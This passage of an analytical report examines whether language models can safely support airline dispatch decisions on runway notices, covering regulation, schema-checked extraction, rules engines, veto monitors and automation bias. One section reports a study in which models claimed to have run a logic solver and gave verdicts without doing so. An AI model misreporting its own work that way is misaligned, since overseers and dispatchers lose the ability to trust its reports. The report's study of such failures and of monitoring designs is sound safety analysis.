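### What EASA has proposed so far

On 10 November 2025, EASA responded to the AI Act with NPA 2025-07, its first proposed rules on AI. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposed specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 and systems built with supervised or unsupervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples or finds patterns without labels. Generative AI, including language models, is to be covered in a later extension. The proposal would therefore exclude a dispatch assistant based on a language model, even though the assistant's level is within scope.

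The public comment period closed in March 2026. EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). EASA had planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to individual parts of aviation.

The concept paper goes further but has no legal force. Its proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, adds Level 3, as well as reinforcement learning (training by reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from an explicit knowledge base). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, an account of the paper's opening chapters, reports that off-the-shelf models, including large language models, may be acceptable if their criticality is strictly limited and their performance is carefully evaluated. The same chapters restrict the paper to systems built for specific jobs and describe artificial general intelligence, a system able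 to do any task, as impossible to certify at present.

It is unclear which of these statements applies to a general-purpose language model, because its developer did not build it for one job but an airline can use it for one. The most natural reading is that EASA would consider a narrow, low-criticality application that contains such a model, but would not approve the model for whatever a dispatcher might ask.

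Companies are already working on such applications. EASA reports that, at one of its events, Lufthansa Group presented an investigation of a troubleshooting assistant based on a language model. A cockpit system that helps crews compare options was a finalist in a competition at EASA's September 2026 conference. Its developer stresses that the pilot makes the decision.

### When a tool needs qualification

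For a dispatch office, EASA's position on tool qualification may matter more than its levels. Qualification is a formal demonstration that a tool is fit for a particular use. EASA wants a tool qualified to a level that matches the risk if people rely on its output in a safety-related activity without fully and independently verifying it. The tool may not need qualification if they do verify the output that way.

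The same model can fall on either side of this line, depending on what the dispatcher does with its answer.

| Use of the model | What the dispatcher checks | Does the principle point to qualification? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests an order in which to read the notices | Reads every notice | Probably not |
| Extracts 400 m from a notice | Compares the figure with that notice | Not for the figure, if the check always happens |
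| Selects the five notices that matter | Reads only those five | Yes, because nobody checks the other notices |
| Answers that the flight may depart | Reads the explanation | Yes |

The first use saves the dispatcher little time, while the third saves a lot because the dispatcher no longer reads everything. So much of the tool's commercial value comes from the uses that would need qualification. A company can't avoid qualification by writing "for advice only" in the manual if dispatchers in practice read only the five notices. Whether people keep doing a full check after months of correct answers is a question about human review.

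Zietsman summarises how DO-330, the companion standard for tools used in developing certified software, treats a tool that has already been qualified. If nothing about the tool or its use has changed, its qualification stands. If only the operating environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must requalify it, though an analysis of the change may show that some of the old evidence remains valid.

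DO-330 doesn't govern dispatch tools, but by its logic, moving a language model to a different GPU would be a change of environment, and a new version of the model would be a changed tool. The earlier experiments with server hardware show why equivalence between GPUs would need proof. With conventional code, an engineer can compare two versions and, if only the fuel calculation differs, retest that part. A retrained model may differ in every weight, and comparing the weights won't show whether it still interprets runway notices the same way, so the airline would probably have to repeat the whole test.

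### The FAA, the joint standard and nuclear regulators

The FAA's roadmap contains no method for approving AI and states that the industry lacks one. Conventional techniques rely on a designer who can explain every aspect of a design, and a system that learned its task has no such designer. The FAA plans to keep the existing safety requirements, begin with low-risk uses and extend the methods as experience grows.

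The FAA's roadmap separates learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which continues to adapt in operation and needs different assurance methods. A language model with frozen weights is learned AI, though the vendor may later replace it with another model. The FAA holds the developer responsible for a system's performance and expects it to provide the assurance. A vendor that sells one model to programmers, students and airlines may not want that role. The roadmap concentrates on aircraft and systems for flight operations, so it offers only indirect guidance for an airline's office software.

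A joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, sets out how to develop and assure machine learning for aircraft and air traffic systems. The seventh draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and don't adapt afterwards. It can't be used where the safety assessment requires assurance stricter than level C. The first issue excludes security and human factors.

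General-purpose language models fit the draft's scope badly. They first learn from unlabelled text, and later training often uses reinforcement learning, which the committee has left for a second issue. Even with an acceptable kind of training, a model would fall outside the draft if a safety assessment found that a wrong yes could lead to a hazardous or catastrophic outcome and that nothing else would reliably stop it.

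The standard has also taken longer than its committee planned. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened the draft to outsiders in August 2025, when publication was planned for June 2026 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development, and Zietsman gives December 2026 as the new target. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 or later, also describes it as in development.

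Nuclear regulators have raised similar concerns. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its 2024 gap assessment, expects physics-based models in roles that are significant for safety. It names as concerns opacity, rare inputs, changes in the kind of data a system receives, and the lack of a test oracle, meaning an independent way to tell whether an output is right. These resemble the conditions under which the 3/n rule fails. A report published by ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, also identifies a lack of traceability of design intent in AI systems.

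A language model that helps a shift supervisor find the operating limits for a broken pump contains no physics. It might still be acceptable if the supervisor always reads the limit in the approved document, which would keep the model out of the safety-significant role. Grosvenor and colleagues similarly argue that language models should not automate consequential safety decisions but can help people express what they want and review evidence. They work for a company whose own system follows this division, so their paper is better evidence of what regulators are asking for than of which design meets those requirements.

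### Are these demands too strict for an advisory tool?

Vendors and airlines reasonably object that a dispatcher may ask a colleague or search the web without anyone certifying either. The dispatcher remains responsible, and mistakes happen under the existing process, as the Melbourne take-offs showed. If a model would catch many of the notices that people overlook, keeping it out of use for years while committees finish their standards could make operations less safe overall.

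Regulators don't require a dispatch adviser to meet the one-in-a-billion limit by itself. That limit applies to the loss of an aircraft, and the adviser is only one of several defences against it. Suppose one flight in 100 has a critical notice and the model misses one in 1,000 of them. If the crew's own calculation catches 99 out of 100 wrong releases, one flight in 10 million reaches the runway with a wrong release. Supporting the model's part of that estimate would take 3,000 trials on critical cases without a miss, which an airline could run.

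The favourable result depends on the crew's check being independent. If the crew prepares from a briefing that the same model wrote, they may miss the same notice the model missed, and in the worst case the rate returns to one in 100,000. Grosvenor and colleagues note that nuclear engineers worry about this kind of failure in digital control systems because identical copies of a program share its faults. Unlike a tired dispatcher, who affects the flights of one shift, a model that misreads one country's notices does so in every office that uses it.

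EASA's proposed Issue 03 would also let an AI system with a demonstrated net safety benefit qualify for an assurance level one step lower, though never for the most catastrophic failures and never below a fixed floor. Applicants could also run a system in shadow operation, where it processes real cases while people decide without it. A year of shadow operation at 1,000 flights a day would include about 3,650 critical notices under the same assumption. It would also measure the error rate of dispatchers, the comparison currently missing from the complaint.

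The opposing argument is that these proposals all assume a bounded domain, which a general-purpose model can't have. It accepts any text, its training covered nearly every subject, and a seemingly harmless change of wording can alter its answer. If the set of possible inputs can't be described, nobody can show that the tests represent it, and declaring a domain doesn't actually bound the inputs.

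This argument is persuasive about the model by itself but less so about an application, because the airline can decide what reaches the model. It can put dispatchers' questions into a fixed form and have ordinary software reject flights from airports outside the list. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is an encouraging precedent, which the FAA cites as a case where machine learning helped develop the logic of a safety system. However, its inputs are mainly quantities such as distance and speed, for which engineers can state ranges, whereas notices are free text.

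It may be possible to define the range of inputs for a system that reads free text, even though nobody could test them all. A camera can also produce far more images than anyone could test, and engineers describe its domain through conditions such as light, rain and viewing angle. A similar list for notices might include the issuing country, the length, whether the period of validity crosses midnight, whether a closure is partial, and whether one notice amends another. A tester could then sample every combination that matters. But engineers have good physical reasons to expect light and rain to affect a camera, while nobody has yet shown that a comparable list captures what makes a language model misread a notice. The applicant must therefore show that its list works.

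The two cases therefore apply to different products. A departure check with a fixed form, a frozen model version and a few thousand error-free critical trials could plausibly meet an evidence requirement scaled to its risk, once rules for language models exist. For an assistant that answers anything a dispatcher types, the airline would have to declare a domain it can't describe, and more error-free trials would not fix that.

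## Rules that decide: limiting the model to translation and proposals

Besides using a fixed form to limit what dispatchers can ask a model, an airline can limit what the model's output can do. In this design, the model turns free text into structured data, and conventional software uses that data to make the decision. The airline hopes to combine the model's ability to read notices with the repeatability of a rules engine.

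### The dispatch case with software deciding

The notice about the shortened runway arrives as text, and the model uses it to fill in a record with named fields. Before any other software uses the record, a program checks it against a schema, which specifies the fields the record must have and the values each may take.

| Field | Value from the model | What the schema requires |
|---|---|---|
| Runway | 09L | A runway that exists at this airport |
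| Length withdrawn | 400 m | A whole number from 0 to 2,800 |
| Start | Tonight, 22:00 UTC | A valid date and time |
| End | Tomorrow, 04:00 UTC | A valid date and time after the start |

The check rejects malformed values such as "about 400" and impossible ones such as 4,000 m withdrawn from a 2,800 m runway. The model can then try again, or a person can fill in the record.

The rules engine takes the 2,300 m and the 150 m penalty from the airline's own databases, so the model cannot influence them. It compares the total, 2,450 m, with 2,400 m and returns "no".

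The model may then put the result into words. The software displays the "No" and the two distances itself, with the model's sentence underneath, so that the model can't change the result. A fixed template ("Needs 2,450 m, available 2,400 m") would serve the dispatcher just as well and leave nothing to check, so an airline needs a model least at this step.

Under this arrangement, the model can't get the comparison wrong, and a remark that the captain is keen to leave can't affect the arithmetic. But the model can still misread the notice. If it records 40 m instead of 400 m, the value passes the schema check, 2,760 m seem to remain, and the engine returns yes.

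### Output limited to a schema

Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing an invalid record, whereas a schema check rejects one after it has been written. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to a valid record, sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%. For example, if only digits may follow "length withdrawn", the model can't write "about" there.

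Restricting the model's output to a schema guarantees the form of the record, but it can also force a wrong value. Suppose a notice doesn't make clear which runway it concerns, and the model gives "unknown" a probability of 60%, "09L" 30% and "27R" 10%. If the schema allows only runway names, the model can't choose "unknown", and the probability of "09L" rises to 75%. A schema for operations therefore needs a way to record that a value is missing, and the rules engine has to stop when it finds a missing value.

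Output in a valid format can also lack required content. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into structured summaries for the next crew. The model generated each whole summary from a single prompt. Every output was valid JSON, a common format for structured data, but none had content in every required section. A crew could have seen no pending tasks in a summary because the model had left them out.

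Information is also lost when the schema has no field for it. A paper from ICAO (2026), the United Nations' aviation agency, reproduces a notice about closed taxiways at Tokyo's Haneda airport. The notice's start and end fields give 9 and 30 April, but a separate schedule limits the closures to between 14:30 and 21:00 UTC on certain days, which don't include the 10th. A record with only a start and an end would show the taxiways as closed at 22:30 on the night of the 10th, when they were open. The schedule also lists days from the 1st, before the notice took effect, which a program must ignore.

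Better instructions help somewhat. In their *Knots* tests, Liu and colleagues gave fields descriptive names, such as "height_upper_limit" instead of "upper", and GPT-4.1-nano's F1 score rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points. They also sent doubtful fields back to the model with a specific reminder, for example that a permanent notice has no end time. This corrected some persistent errors about times but occasionally made correct values wrong.

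Varying the input helped more. In *NOTAM-Evolve*, Liu and colleagues had their model read five paraphrases of each notice and took the majority result. Without this step, average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 72.1%. Voting can catch errors because the five inputs differ. But a paraphrase can introduce its own errors, so the software should include the original notice among the versions it compares.

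### Copying facts and asking narrow questions

After the prototype failed, Microsoft's engineers listed every field of the summary and asked whether its exact value already existed in the log. For over half of the fields it did. A model that generates such a value can only copy it or get it wrong, so they gave those fields to ordinary software. They then divided the work into passes:

1. **Fixed scaffold.** Software copies times, identifiers, severity levels and original descriptions from the log, without using a model.
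2. **Bounded judgement.** The model answers specific questions about each log entry, such as which section it belongs in. Every answer carries the entry's identifier.
3. **Merge without a model.** Software builds each record from the original entry and adds only the fields that the model was asked to supply. If the model has also returned a different time or severity, the software keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.

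A fourth pass has the model link each conclusion to the entries behind it. Microsoft calls this the newest and least validated part.

In the dispatch case, software would copy each notice's serial number, text, and start and end times. The model would fill in only whether the notice shortens a runway, which one, and by how much. Software would then merge the two into one record for every notice in the feed, even if the model skipped it. A skipped notice would leave a blank that stops the check, whereas a free-text briefing would omit it without any warning. This design wouldn't catch a notice that the model wrongly classifies as having no effect on any runway.

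The new design first raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%. Every remaining failure came from a shift in which the operator had logged no system conditions, so the software couldn't distinguish a quiet shift from a fault. The engineers then made the software record what it had checked and note when it had found nothing. Completeness rose to 73% and then to 100%, and stayed there when they switched to another model.

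These figures come from 15 synthetic logs, which the engineers also used to find the faults. The small sample matters less than usual because the code inserts the required sections whatever the model returns. Completeness measures only whether a section has content, which is a more serious limit. The tests didn't measure how often the model misclassified an entry or put it in the wrong section.

### Translating rules into logic

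Someone has to write the rules that the engine applies, and an airline's manuals contain so many that having a model translate them is appealing. The usual target is first-order logic, a formal language for statements with "all", "some", "and", "or" and "not". A program called a solver then works out what follows from the translated rules by searching for contradictions. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of such translation, describes solvers as reliable and explainable but dependent on precise input.

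For the 22:30 departure, the solver would receive the distances, the rule that an aircraft may depart only if the runway is long enough, and the statement "the flight may depart". With 2,450 m needed and 2,400 m available, the statement contradicts the rule, so the answer is no. If nobody has supplied the penalty for the deferred item, both "may depart" and "may not depart" are consistent with the facts, and the solver can report that neither follows. A rules engine that treated the missing penalty as zero would compare 2,300 m with 2,400 m and answer yes.

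The solver can't flag a missing notice in the same way. Any proof that a flight may depart relies on the assumption that there are no notices beyond those in the logic. If the model leaves out the runway notice, the solver will correctly prove from its premises that the full 2,800 m is available.

*Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists typical errors that models make in translation: leaving a parenthesis open, dropping the "for all" from a general rule, inventing a premise, or giving one property two names, such as "like" and "likes". An open parenthesis stops the solver, so somebody will notice it. Using two names is more dangerous because no error appears. If the notice's translation contains "shortened" and the rule refers to "reduced length", the rule never applies.

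Some sentences have no single correct translation. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists this ambiguity as a basic difficulty, along with models leaving out part of a statement. Suppose a notice closes a runway "3 to 5 May, 2200-0400". The last closure could end at 04:00 on the 5th or on the 6th. A formula has to encode one of these readings, and nothing in it shows that the notice allowed another.

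*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) examines how often models mistranslate rules, using a test that needs no correct translation for comparison. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the logic back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, the model diagnoses which step failed and repairs it, up to three times. The test covered 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, although GPT-5.2 produced no usable formula for one of them.

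| Model and rules | Formulas equivalent at first | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, traffic | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, wildlife | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2, traffic | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2, wildlife | 67.1% | 78.9% |

When Claude took over diagnosis from GPT-5.2, the final figures rose to 90.7% and 94.7%. GPT-5.2 had nearly always selected the first translation as the faulty step, largely because it had instructions to examine that step first.

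None of these percentages is an accuracy rate. Two formulas can differ even if the first translation was right, because the second or third went wrong. They can also agree and both be wrong. If the first formula leaves out the hours of the NOTAM, the English version will read "400 m of the runway is closed", and the second formula will leave out the hours too. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate small model to compare the English versions with the original rules. Where the formulas were equivalent, it classified about 16% of the English versions as contradicting the original rule or unrelated to it. That figure is rough because the model makes mistakes on legal text.

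No repair method worked on 26 of the rules. These included conditions that combined "and" with "or", exceptions that the model translated as their opposite, and thresholds that depended on another quantity. Equipment lists contain many rules of this kind. If an item adds 150 m on a dry runway and 250 m on a wet one, a translation that ignores the surface and always adds 150 m will be wrong on a wet runway. Amrollahi and colleagues warn that even translations that pass should not be used in safety-critical applications unless an expert in formal methods has reviewed them.

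*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), the second measurement from 2026, compared five models' answers to 610 questions with known labels. For each question, the models had to classify a clause from a real confidentiality agreement as implying a given statement, contradicting it or leaving it open. They answered in three ways: directly, by writing the logic and reporting what the solver would conclude, or by writing the logic and having software run the solver.

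| Model | Direct answer | Model reports the solver's verdict | Software runs the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48%. For four of the five models, running a real solver gave worse results than answering directly.

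The verdicts in the middle column didn't come from a solver, although that column looks best for several models. The models were instructed to run a solver but reported results without doing so. In 15% to 53% of cases, depending on the model, they reported that a statement followed or was contradicted when the real solver found neither. Since a model's report that it has checked the rules is no evidence that it did, an airline's software has to run the solver itself and pass the verdict on directly.

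Some of the solver's low scores come from code that wouldn't run even after three rounds of correction. This affected none of Claude's translations but 29% of Llama's. Such failures are at least visible. For most models, the solver's most common mistake was to leave a question open because the translation lacked an assumption that a lawyer would take for granted. With direct answers, Claude wrongly found that a statement followed in 20.3% of cases, and with the solver in 3.9%. (The paper's breakdown of Claude's solver errors adds up to 12%, although its accuracy implies 25.5%, so these figures need caution.)

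If dispatch software releases a flight only when it can prove from the rules that the flight is permitted, a missing assumption mostly causes unnecessary refusals. An invented assumption can lead the software to release a flight it should have refused, because a solver given a false premise can prove that almost anything is allowed. In one example, a model added permissions and obligations that were nowhere in the contract.

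People also found the task hard. The two annotators agreed on 81% of the labels. Most of their disagreements were over whether a clause was sufficient to support a statement. Dispatchers probably fill similar gaps in their manuals with assumptions they don't notice, and a human or machine translator would have to write those assumptions down.

A second model asked to check translations can make mistakes too. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to look for invented, mistranslated and omitted premises. The researchers checked 50 of its judgements by hand and found six in which it had missed a subtle error, such as one property substituted for another. It had also rejected some correct translations.

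All these measurements concern rules or contracts, whose translations an expert can review before anyone uses them. The model has to translate every new NOTAM, and there is less time to review each one, so translation errors are harder to remove in advance.

### A monitor that can veto

An airline that can't verify the model may still be able to verify something simpler that supervises it. In the Simplex architecture, which Sha published in 2001, an unverified high-performance component controls a system while conditions are safe. A decision module monitors the system and switches control to a simpler, verified component when the system approaches the edge of its safe range. Grosvenor and colleagues describe how engineers have since applied the pattern to flight control and spacecraft.

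For dispatch, the monitor would check every yes the model proposes before the dispatcher sees it, and the fallback would be to hold the flight until a person has read the notices. Holding the flight is a good fallback because a parked aircraft is safe. An air traffic controller has no equivalent, because aircraft can't stop in midair while someone rereads a message.

The monitor has to get its information independently of the model. A flight-control monitor can read speed and altitude from sensors. But if the model wrongly reports "length withdrawn: 0 m", a dispatch monitor that relies on that value will repeat the engine's calculation and confirm its incorrect "yes". The dispatch monitor has to read the official notices directly and use a different method from the model's to interpret them.

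Even a simple word search could help by blocking a yes whenever a notice in force names the departure runway and the model's record shows no effect on that runway. Suppose an airline has 1,000 flights a day, ten of them with a critical notice, and the model misses 5% of those notices. It would give one wrong yes every two days. If the word search catches 90% of these errors, one gets through every 20 days. But the search can't distinguish a shortened runway from a broken light, so it might also stop 200 harmless flights a day. Dispatchers would then have to read 200 notices a day to find one real problem about every two days.

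Grosvenor and colleagues argue that control requires a check that can block an action, and that telling a model to be careful doesn't qualify. The distinction is sound, because a prompt that tells the model never to approve a flight with too little runway is only more text for the model to process. A check written in code applies whatever the model generates, but it covers only the conditions that someone has programmed.

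### How much the published systems prove

People often cite three systems as evidence for combining learned models with rules. Only some of their results involve language models, and none measures the dispatch design as a whole.

GURU, the system that Grosvenor and colleagues built for engineering simulation and operations, divides authority most strictly. Language models translate people's requests into records with explicit types and units. Other learned models propose and rank actions. A rules engine can block an action, switch to a fallback or refer the matter to a person. Validated physics software makes the final decision.

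The main evidence for its rules comes from an experiment on grids, the meshes of small cells that engineers lay over an aircraft's shape to simulate airflow. The full system's grids captured 98% of the thin layer of air next to the surface, compared with 85% when the rules were removed. Removing either of two learned components reduced that share more, by 23 and 18 points. The experiment used an earlier grid generator on 312 aircraft surfaces and didn't test whether rules can catch a language model's mistakes.

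In GURU's satellite tests, a specialised prediction model assessed the risk of collisions in orbit better than language models trained for the task. Like the flight-path results, this supports using specialised models for numerical work, but it has little bearing on reading notices.

GURU's design also relies on validated physics, which covers only part of the dispatch case. A physical calculation can confirm a take-off distance, but it cannot confirm that a notice withdraws 400 m.

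Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026), in *World2Rules*, used a language model to extract facts from accident and incident reports, and a model that can interpret images to extract them from pictures of normal airport traffic. A separate program then searched for rules that covered the dangerous situations and none of the normal ones, discarding reports whose extracted facts were inconsistent. It learned 15 readable rules from 300 reports. One rule gives a collision warning when an aircraft is landing on a runway that another is crossing.

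The researchers tested the rules on 38 runway scenarios, 28 of them real. The rules caught 39 of the 44 dangerous examples (88.6%) and raised no false alarms on the 44 safe ones, for an F1 score of 94.0%. Rules that GPT-4o wrote directly from the reports scored 70.4%. This is good evidence that checking a model's proposals for consistency improves them, although GPT-4o is an older model and didn't receive the data on normal traffic.

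Missing five of 44 dangers would still be too many if people relied on the system alone. The researchers also dropped rules that covered few examples because these might reflect noise, but that could remove a rule about a rare kind of accident. A hand-written set of rules got every scenario right, but the researchers wrote it to confirm that their 13 basic terms could describe all the scenarios, so it isn't a fair comparison. Its success still suggests experts could write the rules themselves when the vocabulary is this small. The vocabulary has no terms for time, so it couldn't express that a runway is shortened only from 22:00.

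*NASP-T* (Al Machot and Al Machot, 2025) uses language models that are small classifiers. They assign categories to aviation incident reports and can't write text. The paper derives rules from the training data and expert knowledge, such as "an engine failure implies an emergency landing", and penalises the models during training whenever a prediction breaks a rule.

| Model | Rule violations without penalty | With the strongest penalty | Average F1 across categories |
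|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 323 | 44 | 0.589, then 0.588 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 1,159 | 0 | 0.448, then 0.073 |

On 7,077 test reports, DistilBERT became far more consistent with no real loss of accuracy. DeBERTa-v3 became perfectly consistent, but only because it had become almost useless as a classifier. A classifier that never predicts an engine failure can't break the rule about engine failures, so a count of violations means little without a measure of accuracy.

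The rules were usually but not always true. The one about engine failures had a confidence of 0.85, so a report of an engine failure without an emergency landing may be a correct exception. The method would still push a model to predict the landing. Because the penalty applies only during training, nothing prevents violations when the model is in use, as the 44 remaining violations show. A rules engine with a veto would have blocked all 44, including any that were correct exceptions.

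### Does this restore determinism?

The rules engine returns the same answer for the same record, but the model can produce a different record if a notice is reworded or the server load changes. The system as a whole gives consistent answers only if the model produces the same record each time.

An airline can solve much of this without a deterministic server by having the model read each notice once, when it arrives. The airline then stores the record under the notice's serial number and uses it for every flight. All dispatchers get answers based on the same reading, and an auditor can see which values the engine used. If the airport replaces the notice, the new serial number triggers a new reading.

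But the stored record may be wrong. Suppose the airport is three hours behind UTC and the model mistakes the notice's UTC times for local ones. It adds three hours and records 01:00 to 07:00 instead of 22:00 to 04:00. Both times are valid and in the right order, so the record passes the schema check. The engine then allows the 22:30 flight because it falls outside the recorded period. It will repeat this mistake on every replay and for every other affected departure before 01:00. If the model had read the notice again for each flight, its readings might have differed, and someone might have noticed the error.

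Storing the reading therefore makes the first one more important, but it also makes checking less work, because one person can compare the record with the notice before any flight uses it, instead of every dispatcher checking it separately. In this example, software could catch the error by copying the times from the notice's fields, as in Microsoft's first pass.

Rules also omit cases their writers didn't foresee. Suppose a notice leaves the full runway open but closes the only taxiway to its far end, so aircraft have to start their take-off 500 m further along. The notice doesn't shorten the runway, so a model that fills in the schema correctly will record a withdrawal of 0 m. The engine will allow the flight because no rule covers taxiways. A general-purpose model given the whole notice might have flagged the problem, so limiting the model to a few fields can prevent it from catching such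 cases.

The usual remedy is to have the model sort every notice into a known type or "other". The engine gives no answer until a person has dealt with the notices in "other". This depends on the model assigning "other" to notices that fit no known type, and on the category staying small enough for people to read. A programmer can then write and test a rule for each unforeseen case.

This design makes the decision repeatable and readable, and it keeps the model's contribution small enough to inspect, but the model's translation can still be wrong. The result is still much easier to audit than a free-text answer. If the flight wrongly gets a yes, the auditor can compare four values with one notice and see which is wrong, without interpreting the model's reasoning. The system is also easier to approve, since engineers can assure the rules by conventional methods and concentrate their testing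 on the translation.

### The alternative of using no language model

An airline could leave out the model and use software that extracts information from the notices by matching word patterns. In the *Knots* tests, pattern matching scored an F1 of 36% on runway and taxiway notices, against 84% for the best language model and 52% for an older kind of trained extraction program. A specialist might have written better patterns than those tested, but the difference is too large for that alone to explain.

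Pattern matching and language models also fail differently. A pattern that doesn't match usually returns nothing, so the software can detect the failure, whereas a model nearly always returns a plausible value. An airline could use both and accept a reading only when they agree. In the *NOTAM-Evolve* test, pattern matching got 44.3% of runway notices right, so at most that share could be correctly accepted without human review, and dispatchers would still have to read more than half.

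A better alternative is to replace free text with structured data. An airport could issue a notice with the closed section, the hours and the days in separate fields, which the rules engine could use directly without a model having to infer them. Japan's civil aviation authority has been testing such digital notices. The Haneda notice, with its long list of taxiway sections, made the data for one area so large that the authority raised the maximum size to 300 kilobytes and tested again. A person could still enter a wrong value, but the airport could correct it at the source for everyone.

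Structured notices help only where airports issue them, and airlines also fly to places that will keep sending free text for many years. Meanwhile, companies are selling translation alone. *ForeFlight Adds AI Summaries For NOTAMs* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the flight-planning app ForeFlight added plain-language versions of NOTAMs in July 2026 and kept the original coded notices available. Pilots who doubt a translation can read the original, but there is no rules engine to catch a mistranslation they don't question.

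An airline can combine these approaches notice by notice. Where structured data exists, the engine should use it without the model. For free text, the model can propose values, and the record should mark them as the model's reading so that nobody mistakes them for official data. If the answer depends on one of those values, as it does on the 400 m, a person should check that value against the notice before the flight leaves. The software can find these values by rerunning the engine, leaving out one of the model's readings each time. But it can test only the readings it has, so if the model wrongly recorded a notice as harmless, the separate word search would have to flag it for a dispatcher.

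## Human review: when a person can catch the model's errors

Vendors and airlines often defend an imperfect model by pointing out that it only advises and that a person decides. Legally that is true of dispatch, because the captain and the dispatcher answer for the release whatever software they use. But being responsible for a wrong "Yes" doesn't by itself help a dispatcher notice it. The defence makes four assumptions about the person who reviews the answer:

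- The dispatcher has time to check. At 22:10, with six other flights to release, this one may get a minute.
- The dispatcher has information that doesn't come from the model. A briefing by the same model may leave out the same notice.
- The dispatcher has the skill to recognise the error. Someone who has rarely planned a flight without the tool may not know which notices to expect at an airport.
- The dispatcher has a reason to look. After 5,000 correct answers, a wrong "Yes" looks like all the others.

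### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it adequately. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two resulting errors. A commission error is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a dispatcher who has read the NOTAM might still release the flight because the model answered "Yes". An omission error is failing to act because the software didn't prompt the user. For example, a dispatcher might never read the NOTAM because the model didn't mention it.

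Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid noticed 97% of them. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

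Language models could make the problem worse. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that their fluent explanations make advice more credible, and that they sound equally confident on every subject, so users who have no checking procedures of their own have little to judge by. It also cites evidence that people skip verification most when they are mentally overloaded. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, considers it plausible that generative models increase automation bias but found no study that tested this directly.

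### Experiments with wrong advice

The best figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
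|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions without using a language model, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice presented as coming from an AI. Reading a mammogram requires a judgement that experts can dispute, whereas a dispatcher who opens the right NOTAM can see that 400 m of runway is unavailable. Dispatchers might therefore catch more errors if they open the NOTAM.

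*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a larger simulated study, with 223 health professionals. Correct advice made an accurate diagnosis ten times as likely, and wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached unaided. (The tenfold figure is probably a ratio of odds, since a probability already above 10% can't increase tenfold.)

Studies with real language models suggest the same but provide less detail. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based aid that made suggestions while physicians were still gathering information, and also reports signs of overreliance.

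People also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so even the physicians who could consult it scored well below it.

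*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, measured how often people accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice. The advice was wrong in 25% of trials. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, but about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart. Their decisions were right in at most 64% of trials, whereas always following the advice would have been right in 75%.

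Richer interfaces changed how often participants agreed with the advice without improving their judgement. With one interface, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and rejected 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% of the correct advice and rejected 35.4% of the wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. An airline therefore can't assume that dispatchers will be better at rejecting a wrong "Yes" when a well-written reason appears beside it.

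*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients. A classifier did hardly better than chance at telling from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had prepared the consultation, and the trial found no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence that physicians in that clinic weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. It doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment, because the trial didn't compare their responses to right and wrong advice.

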